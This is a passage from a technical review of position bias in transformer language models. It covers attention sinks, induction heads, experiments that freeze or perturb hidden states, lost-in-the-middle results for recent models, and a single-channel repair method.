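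They argue that the cause is the lack of mixing. Most positions average the value vectors of several tokens, while the first position passes on its own vector unchanged. When they filled an input with copies of one token, which also leaves nothing to mix, massive activations appeared at every position in Llama-3.2-3B. This effect was weaker and less consistent in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced GPT-2's attention sink to the learned embedding of position 1. The first layer's feed-forward network turns this embedding into very large values in three entries of the hidden state. In later layers, a constant that the model adds to every query interacts with these entries and raises the attention score that every other position gives to position 1. The researchers changed one part at a time and measured the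 average attention to position 1 in layers 4 to 11 on 40-token inputs.

| Change to GPT-2 | Average attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Replace the embedding of position 1 with that of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove the constant added to queries | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |

Which token comes first makes almost no difference. Other models form attention sinks without learned position embeddings or a constant in the queries, so a mechanism that depends on these cannot be universal.

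### What sinks do

Gu and colleagues give the best evidence that a sink can work without contributing any content. They trained small models in which every head had an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. This key became the sink in 73% of heads, the first token was no longer a sink in any head, and the models predicted text as well as models without it. When they replaced the softmax in a billion-parameter model with a function whose weights need not add up to 1, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and predictions were only slightly worse. This supports the idea that sinks absorb attention that the softmax would otherwise force onto other tokens.

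Barbero and colleagues argue that this absorption is useful because it limits how much information the layers mix. They examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the start token unless the previous token is an apostrophe. The start token's value vector has the smallest norm in the input, so the head does almost nothing by default. When they removed the start token, the effect of changing one word in the input spread much further through the hidden states. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that some tasks, in which a model must respond only to a trigger, require a sink.

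Attention sinks may help explain why recency rises so slowly with depth in trained models. A head that attends to a sink moves little information between positions, so importance stays at the same positions through more layers. A real model whose heads are mostly inactive could therefore mix information as little as the evenly averaging network that matched the measured recency fraction.

Some researchers think sinks store information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the idea of an unused position with a study that describes the sink as a place where the model stores information for later. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites evidence that sinks in models of images and text encode global information. In a decoder-only model, the hidden state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so a sink there could not store a summary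 of the text that follows, though a sink at a later position could summarize the tokens up to that point.

The first token can still act as an attention sink even when the model has a dedicated one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added a learned sink, but in several heads the first token still received most of the absorbed attention. The final design omits the learned sink.

### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

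Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, but they do not require an unusually large hidden state. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) gradually removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models during further training. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's hidden state jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In the version without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer.

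The sinks mostly remained. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, much less than the change in length. However, the models already had sinks and the additional training was short, so the sinks may be left over from the earlier training. Sun and colleagues offer broader support, since they found that a different arrangement of normalisation can suppress massive activations while preserving sinks.

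The length of the first hidden state and the attention it receives could therefore each separately cause a bump in the position profiles. Comparing profiles of GPT-2 Medium with and without normalisation could help to distinguish the two causes.

### Attention as an explanation

Rahimi and colleagues chose conductance over attention weights partly because of a dispute, begun in 2019, over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace showed that a text classifier could often make nearly the same prediction with very different attention weights. Serrano and Smith found that the inputs with the highest weights were often not the ones that mattered most to a classifier's decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a trained model's own weights are not meaningless just because alternatives exist, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one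 expects from an explanation.

Attention sinks strengthen the critics' case when attention is used to measure the importance of each position. Averaging over many texts would mostly cancel out errors that vary from word to word, but a sink receives excess attention at the same position in almost every input. A profile of raw attention weights would therefore exaggerate primacy no matter how many texts it covered.

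The weights are still informative. In the example, a weight of 0.80 on the first token shows that the head is largely inactive, which matters to the prediction, but it is a poor measure of how much the first token's content contributes.

### Primacy and recency in single heads

Averaging over heads can hide differences in which positions they attend to. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models and gave them 500 common tokens in random order, then the same sequence again. They measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to every token in the first. In models trained on Wikipedia text, heads near the input attended more to the beginning and end of the list, while heads near the output attended more to recent tokens and those next to the matching token. Models trained on a larger collection of web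 text had more complicated patterns.

Attention heads called induction heads cause the preference for neighbours. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the input. When Mistry and colleagues disabled the strongest induction heads, about 5% of all heads, the models no longer tended to predict the next token of the list. Disabling other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect.

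*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to larger models. The researchers repeated one token several times among random tokens and measured the probability the model gave to each token that had followed it. Mistral-7B favoured tokens that followed later occurrences, while Gemma-2-9B's preference moved from the middle towards the end as the number of repetitions grew. The researchers also removed between 1 and 100 induction heads from four transformers and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. Removing induction heads lowered the probability of the correct continuations more in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the differences in the other three were small.

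These experiments show that induction heads are important for repeating a sequence, but not that they create primacy or recency. Bajaj and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sinks amplify primacy by steering induction heads towards early occurrences. Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, also favoured early occurrences, so primacy does not require a sink. Induction heads probably do not cause the bump in ten-word windows, because they need a repeated token and many windows that short contain none.

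### Whether the early bump is a sink

Rahimi and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues to connect the bump to attention sinks, but they don't support the connection with a measurement of attention. The connection is plausible because both effects occur at the beginning of the input and persist without meaningful word order. Gu and colleagues still found sinks in 91% of Llama-3-8B's heads when the input was random tokens. If several initial tokens act as sinks, the bump could also extend to position 2. The bump can also appear in layers below the sinks, since the hidden state at position 1 after the first layer later becomes the sink.

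However, a network can have an early bump without any sink. In the evenly averaging network with ten positions, the slot importance of the first three positions is 0.123, 0.098 and 0.086 two layers below the top. Position 1 stands out because all later positions draw on it, directly and through other positions. To attribute a bump to a sink, researchers would have to show that it is larger than this effect alone would produce.

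The zero baseline raises a further problem for GPT-2 because setting the first token's embedding to zero leaves the sink almost intact. If the position embeddings stay fixed, the sink is probably present all the way from the baseline to the real input, and conductance assigns no importance to something that does not change. The sink could still affect the profile indirectly by slowing how quickly importance moves to later positions.

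Unlike GPT-2, Llama-3-8B adds no position embeddings to its hidden states. When all the token embeddings are zero, every hidden state is zero too, and the large values at position 1 develop along the path. Conductance can therefore capture the formation of the sink, so a sink is a better explanation for the bump in Llama-3-8B than in GPT-2. However, this reasoning does not predict how large the bump will be in a given model, since Phi-2 also uses RoPE but has a low primacy fraction at all depths.

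For GPT-2, the most direct test would be to replace the embedding of position 1 with that of position 2 and recompute the profiles. This replacement reduces attention to the first position from 0.563 to 0.017, so a bump caused by the sink should shrink sharply. If the bump kept its size, the sink could not be the main cause.

Llama-3-8B has no position embedding to replace, so it needs a different test. Researchers could compute the conductance twice, once as usual and once with the attention weights fixed at their values for the real input. This blocks every effect that works through queries and keys but leaves the contributions of the value vectors. If the bump disappeared, it would depend on changes in attention, as expected if the first token is a sink with a short value vector. If the bump remained, the content of the first word would be the more likely cause.

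## Tests that change hidden states or move information

Nobody appears to have run those tests of the early bump, but researchers have changed hidden states in other ways that are relevant to the rise in recency. If a model's upper layers rely mainly on the last position, damaging the hidden states at all earlier positions from some layer onwards should do little harm. Other experiments move a fact to another place in the input, without changing the model, to test whether the model can use the fact there.

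### Replacing the hidden states of earlier positions

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, and Llemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They chose a layer and interfered with every position except the one making the prediction:

- To add noise, they replaced each hidden state after that layer with a random vector of the same length, or shuffled its entries. The later layers then ran as usual.
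- To freeze the hidden states, they copied them unchanged to all later layers. The last position could still read them, but the model did not process them any further.
- In a separate test, they skipped attention in all later layers, so that no information moved between positions.

Freezing disrupts a model much less than noise does. In the three-token network from the earlier example, replacing the hidden states at positions 1 and 2 with noise after the first layer removes 24/72 of the final sum. Freezing both positions at the input removes nothing and only changes the shares of "She", "left" and "the" from 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72 to 20/72, 20/72 and 32/72. A model that still works when its earlier positions are frozen may therefore still depend on them.

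| Task | Freezing does little harm | Noise does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a country's capital | From about layer 15 in all three general models | From about layers 20 to 25 |
| Single-digit sums (Llemma) | From layer 16 | Only in the top 10% of layers |
| Finding an answer in a paragraph (SQuAD) | From layer 20 in Llama2, 25 in Yi and 30 in Mistral | From layers 25 to 27 in Llama2, never completely in Yi or Mistral |
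| Summarising news articles | From layer 20 in Llama2 and in the top layers of Yi, with a small loss in Mistral | Only in the top layers of Yi |

The results for capitals fit the profiles well. The models answered about as accurately as usual when noise replaced every earlier hidden state in the top 30% of the layers. In almost all cases, interfering at or below a critical layer reduced accuracy nearly to chance, while interfering above it did much less harm. The critical layer ranged from layer 8 for freezing in Llama2-7B to layer 25 for shuffling in Yi-6B.

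The researchers also replaced the hidden states of a single word, swapping those of "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" for those of "France" from another prompt. When they did this in the lower two thirds of the network, the models tended to answer "Paris". When they did it in the top third, the models still answered "Rome". By then the information about Italy had moved to other positions, though this swap alone does not show that it had reached the last position.

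Earlier positions can still have importance when accuracy is unchanged. In the evenly averaging network that matched the measured recency fraction, the last of ten positions has about 75% of the importance after layer 24 of 32, so noise at the other nine would disturb about a quarter of the final sum. Accuracy changes only when another token gets a higher logit than the correct one, so noise can lower the correct token's logit without changing the answer. Like the earlier experiment by Shi and colleagues, this one supports the direction of the recency trend but can't be used to check the size of the fractions.

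### Tasks in which late layers still need earlier positions

A model needs only one cue from the question to name a capital, because the rest is in its weights. In SQuAD, the answer is in the paragraph, and a summary draws on many parts of an article. More information has to reach the last position in these tasks, which may be why late layers still need the earlier positions. The task does not fully explain the difference, because Llama2-7B tolerated noise on SQuAD and Mistral-7B did not.

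Studies of arithmetic give conflicting evidence. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped attention in Llemma's upper layers, its accuracy on sums such as 1 + 2 + 3 fell to chance, regardless of the layer at which they started skipping. They suggest that every token in a sum matters, so the model would have to use attention throughout. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in Llama-3-8B.

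Researchers first delayed all communication between positions in a 32-layer model that was solving sums. After a chosen layer, they replaced each token's hidden state with its average over other sums that had the same token in the same place. This removes information about the other numbers but keeps the general form of the task. For sums of three numbers, delaying communication through the first 15 layers did little harm, but accuracy collapsed when the delay covered 16. They then let only the last position read from the others, and only in the sixteenth and seventeenth layers. The model still solved 99.5% of the sums it could normally solve.

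Multiplication suffered more from these restrictions. Llama-3-8B kept 71% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B only 50%.

Attention sinks may explain part of the conflict. Mamidanna and colleagues always let every position attend to the start token, because performance collapsed without it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed this access when they skipped attention, and their noise also overwrote the hidden state at the first position. Some of the harm they measured could come from losing the sink rather than information about the numbers. Repeating the noise test with the first position intact would show how much of the harm came from losing the sink.

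A transfer within two layers is compatible with the steady rise in the recency fraction if the transfer happens at different layers for different predictions, since many sudden steps can average out to a smooth curve. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how twelve models combine the pieces of a split word. Replacing the hidden state of the first piece with one from a successful run helped only up to a certain layer, by which point the information had already moved to the next position. The depth of that layer varied between models, depending on the type of position encoding.

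Late layers may also need only a few of the earlier positions. *FastKV* (2025), which proposes a faster way to process long inputs, compared the sets of most important tokens at different layers. The sets changed quickly with depth up to about layer 15, then stayed much the same. The method therefore processes the full input in the lower layers and only selected tokens in the upper ones.

Freezing hidden states can also save computation. According to *RidgeFill* (2026), the method in *POP* (2026) skips the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the last. Each skipped layer computes its keys and values from the unchanged hidden states, much as in the freezing experiment. A related method, SwiftKV, retrains parts of the skipped layers on about 680 million tokens to recover quality, so skipping can reduce quality in ways that short questions about capitals do not show. SPEED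 removes the prompt tokens from the upper layers but keeps a start token there, which is another reason to treat the first position separately in such tests.

Inserting new information at earlier positions does not work well in late layers either. Shi and colleagues ran one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on a text and passed its hidden states to a second copy, which had to answer a question. This worked when they took the hidden states from early layers and inserted them into early layers, but performance dropped considerably when they inserted them into later layers.

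The reverse experiment changes only the last position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) replaced that position's hidden state in layer 27, 29 or 31 of Llama 3.1 8B with one from a run in which the model had reasoned step by step. Some replacements led the model to the correct answer, so a single hidden state in a late layer can be enough to determine the answer.

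### Moving the needed fact

Nelson Liu and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind in 2023. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts that they gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In a second task, the models had to look up the value for a given key in a long list. Accuracy was highest when the answer was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points when the answer was in the middle.

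Later researchers did not always find this "lost in the middle" effect, and Veseli and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to input length. The 2023 tests used up to about 6,000 tokens, while a benchmark with about 100,000 tokens showed no dip in the middle. Veseli and colleagues therefore measured length as a share of the context window, the longest input a model accepts. They tested six models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and placed a short passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text.

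The dip was strongest in inputs that filled up to half of the window. In longer inputs, accuracy for a passage at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy at the end held steady. With a full window, Llama-3-70B reasoned best about passages at the end and worst about those at the beginning. The ten-word inputs behind the position profiles fill less than 1% of an 8,000-token window, while the shortest inputs in this study filled 6%.

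Veseli and colleagues also asked two questions about each passage, one that the passage answers directly and one that requires combining several statements. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of the reasoning questions correctly when it had also answered the direct question correctly, but only 38% when it had not. When the direct answer was correct, position affected reasoning accuracy much less. This suggests that models have more trouble finding a fact in the middle than reasoning about it once they have found it. However, this evidence is correlational, and some passages may make both questions easier.

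### The role of training

Veseli and colleagues suspect that models favour both ends of shorter inputs because they train mostly on short texts. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports results consistent with text length playing a role. With inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, Hunyuan-A13B was worst at predicting an answer when the needed text was 30% to 80% of the way through the input. Further training on long texts greatly reduced this weakness.

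In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), Salvatore, Wang and Zhang controlled the training task. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B from scratch to recall lists of 64 random nouns. One task required the whole list in any order, and another required only the last $n$ items, with $n$ chosen at random from 1 to 7. In the latter task, every trial required the last item, but only one in seven required the seventh from the end if all values of $n$ were equally likely.

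Models trained on the whole-list task recalled nearly everything and tended to begin with the first item, while models trained on the other task favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks had U-shaped accuracy. After the same training, Llama-3.2-1B still recalled almost the whole list, but it began its answers at either end of the list. Similar patterns appeared when models completed sequences of symbols.

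The researchers then disrupted the attention layers with strong sinks. Whole-list recall fell most for the first item, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U shape. Recall of the last few items alone did not change significantly. Disrupting a whole layer affects more than its sink, but disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only near those positions. This is good evidence that sinks support primacy in these small models, and it is stronger evidence than the correlation between sinks and the bump in the position profiles.

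The experiments show that a task can produce a U shape. They don't show that ordinary text produces it in the same way, because input influence is already U-shaped in untrained networks.

### Realistic search results and models of 2026

Most of these tests place one useful passage among irrelevant ones. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system adds passages to a model's input, and several of them may be useful or misleading. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*

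When one of five passages was useful, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 80.8% of questions correctly with that passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. Across these controlled tests, position changed accuracy by up to 5 points. Misleading passages also had more effect at the beginning or end, where the model's probability of answering from one when it should have declined was 36–44%, compared with 28–34% in the middle.

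The order of passages hardly mattered with real search results. Putting the highest-ranked passages in the positions where Qwen had done best gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for a random order. No ordering differed significantly from random in any of the four models. The researchers attribute this to search systems ranking both useful and misleading passages highly, so a favoured position strengthens the influence of both. The inputs contained only five or ten passages, so order could still matter in much longer ones.

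Li and colleagues repeated the 2023 document test with eight models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. They used 20 documents per question and 500 questions per language, and put the answer at five positions. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for four of the models.

| Model | English | Average over four languages |
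|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Most models still had a U-shaped curve, but it was shallow in the larger ones. The smallest gaps may be partly due to chance. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst of five accuracies, so it can never be negative, and with 500 questions, a 2-point gap is a difference of ten correct answers. More capable models have appeared since, and their gaps could be even smaller.

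Accuracy varied even less with position when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which this reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In about two thirds of them, the model had compared conflicting documents or better identified the relevant one. A model that reasons in writing can also copy a fact from the middle of its input to near the end, where later predictions can use it more easily, but the study did not test this explanation.

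The pattern also depends on the task. On multiple-choice questions, models were generally more accurate when the correct answer was the first option, with no similar advantage for the last option. The gaps could also be much larger. GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions in Chinese varied by 20.8 points with the position of the correct option, even when it was prompted to think step by step.

### Scaling one channel of the hidden states

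Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, tried to correct position bias inside the model. They found that the average value of some channels (individual entries of a hidden state) rises or falls steadily from the start of the input to the end, even when the text is random.

The causal mask is the main source of this channel's signal. In Mistral-7B, Yu and colleagues stopped tokens 400 to 600 from attending to earlier ones, and the channel changed sharply at those positions. Shifting the position encoding of the same tokens by 200 places changed it only slightly.

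They then gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for one value. In layers 2 to 8, they stopped the pair containing it from attending to earlier pairs, which made its hidden states more like those of the first pair. Accuracy rose, as did attention to that pair in layers 15 to 20. A pair in the middle of the list received almost as much attention as one at the beginning. Since the researchers had not changed layers 15 to 20 directly, the hidden states must have carried the effect to those layers. The result resembles Kiya and colleagues' finding that a position can become a sink when it attends only to itself.

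The repair multiplies one channel by a factor below 1. In five of the eight models the factor was 0, which erases the channel. The change affects only the last token's query and the keys it is compared with, so attention from all other positions is computed as before. In most of the 7-billion-parameter models, the researchers applied the repair in layers 10 to 25 of 32, because changing the first or last layers made the output unstable. The table shows accuracy before and after the repair, averaged over five placements of the needed information.

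| Model | Layers changed | Questions about 20 documents | Lookup among 140 key-value pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10–25 | 31.3 → 40.6 | 55.6 → 63.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 10–34 | 44.1 → 49.3 | 71.0 → 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 10–25 | 59.5 → 60.9 | 94.2 → 94.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 10–22 | 28.0 → 34.6 | 82.3 → 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 10–25 | 56.8 → 58.3 | 79.6 → 92.5 |
| MPT-30B | 10–42 | 47.4 → 50.0 | 50.7 → 65.9 |

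The largest gains were 9.3 points on the documents and 15.2 on the lookup task, but LLaMA-2-13B lost 17.1 points on lookup. The gains on the documents are better evidence that the repair generalises, because the researchers chose the channel and the factor using 100 lookup examples.

Average accuracy can rise without reducing position bias. In LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy on the document questions rose at all five positions, but the gap between the best and worst positions widened from 14.4 points to 18.2 because the last position gained most. In Gemma-7B, however, the gap on the lookup task shrank from 37.6 points to 3.8.

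The effect was also small on LongBench, a set of 16 more varied tasks, where no model's average changed by more than 1.3 points. Yu and colleagues note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 already do almost perfectly on retrieval tests, which leaves little for this method to improve.

### Average importance and correct answers

A position profile alone cannot show whether a model will use a fact when a question depends on it. Suppose an input contains ten facts, and the fifth is the code for a door. The code is irrelevant to 99 of 100 questions, and in each of those it supplies 1% of the change in the logit. In the one question about the door, it supplies 70%, and the model answers correctly. The code's average share is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 70%, or about 1.7%, compared with an even share of 10%.

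A second model might give the code a share of 1.7% in every question and get the question about the door wrong. Both models would have the same average importance at that position. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure the code's importance separately for the questions that depend on it.

Yu and colleagues studied attention in Mistral-7B as it retrieved values from a list of key-value pairs. In the lower layers, the last token attended mostly to the beginning and end of the list, wherever the needed pair was. From about layer 14, some heads attended to the needed pair itself, but less when it was in the middle, where accuracy was also lower. Doubling the attention weights on a needed pair in the middle made the model retrieve its value more often, which is causal evidence that attention to the needed pair affects accuracy, at least in this task.

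Nobody appears to have computed layer conductance for lost-in-the-middle prompts and checked whether a low score for the needed fact predicts a wrong answer. Researchers could test this by computing the scores in Gemma-7B before and after the channel repair, with the needed pair in the middle of the list. If accuracy rose but the pair's importance stayed the same at every layer, the scores would be a poor guide to whether the model can use a fact.
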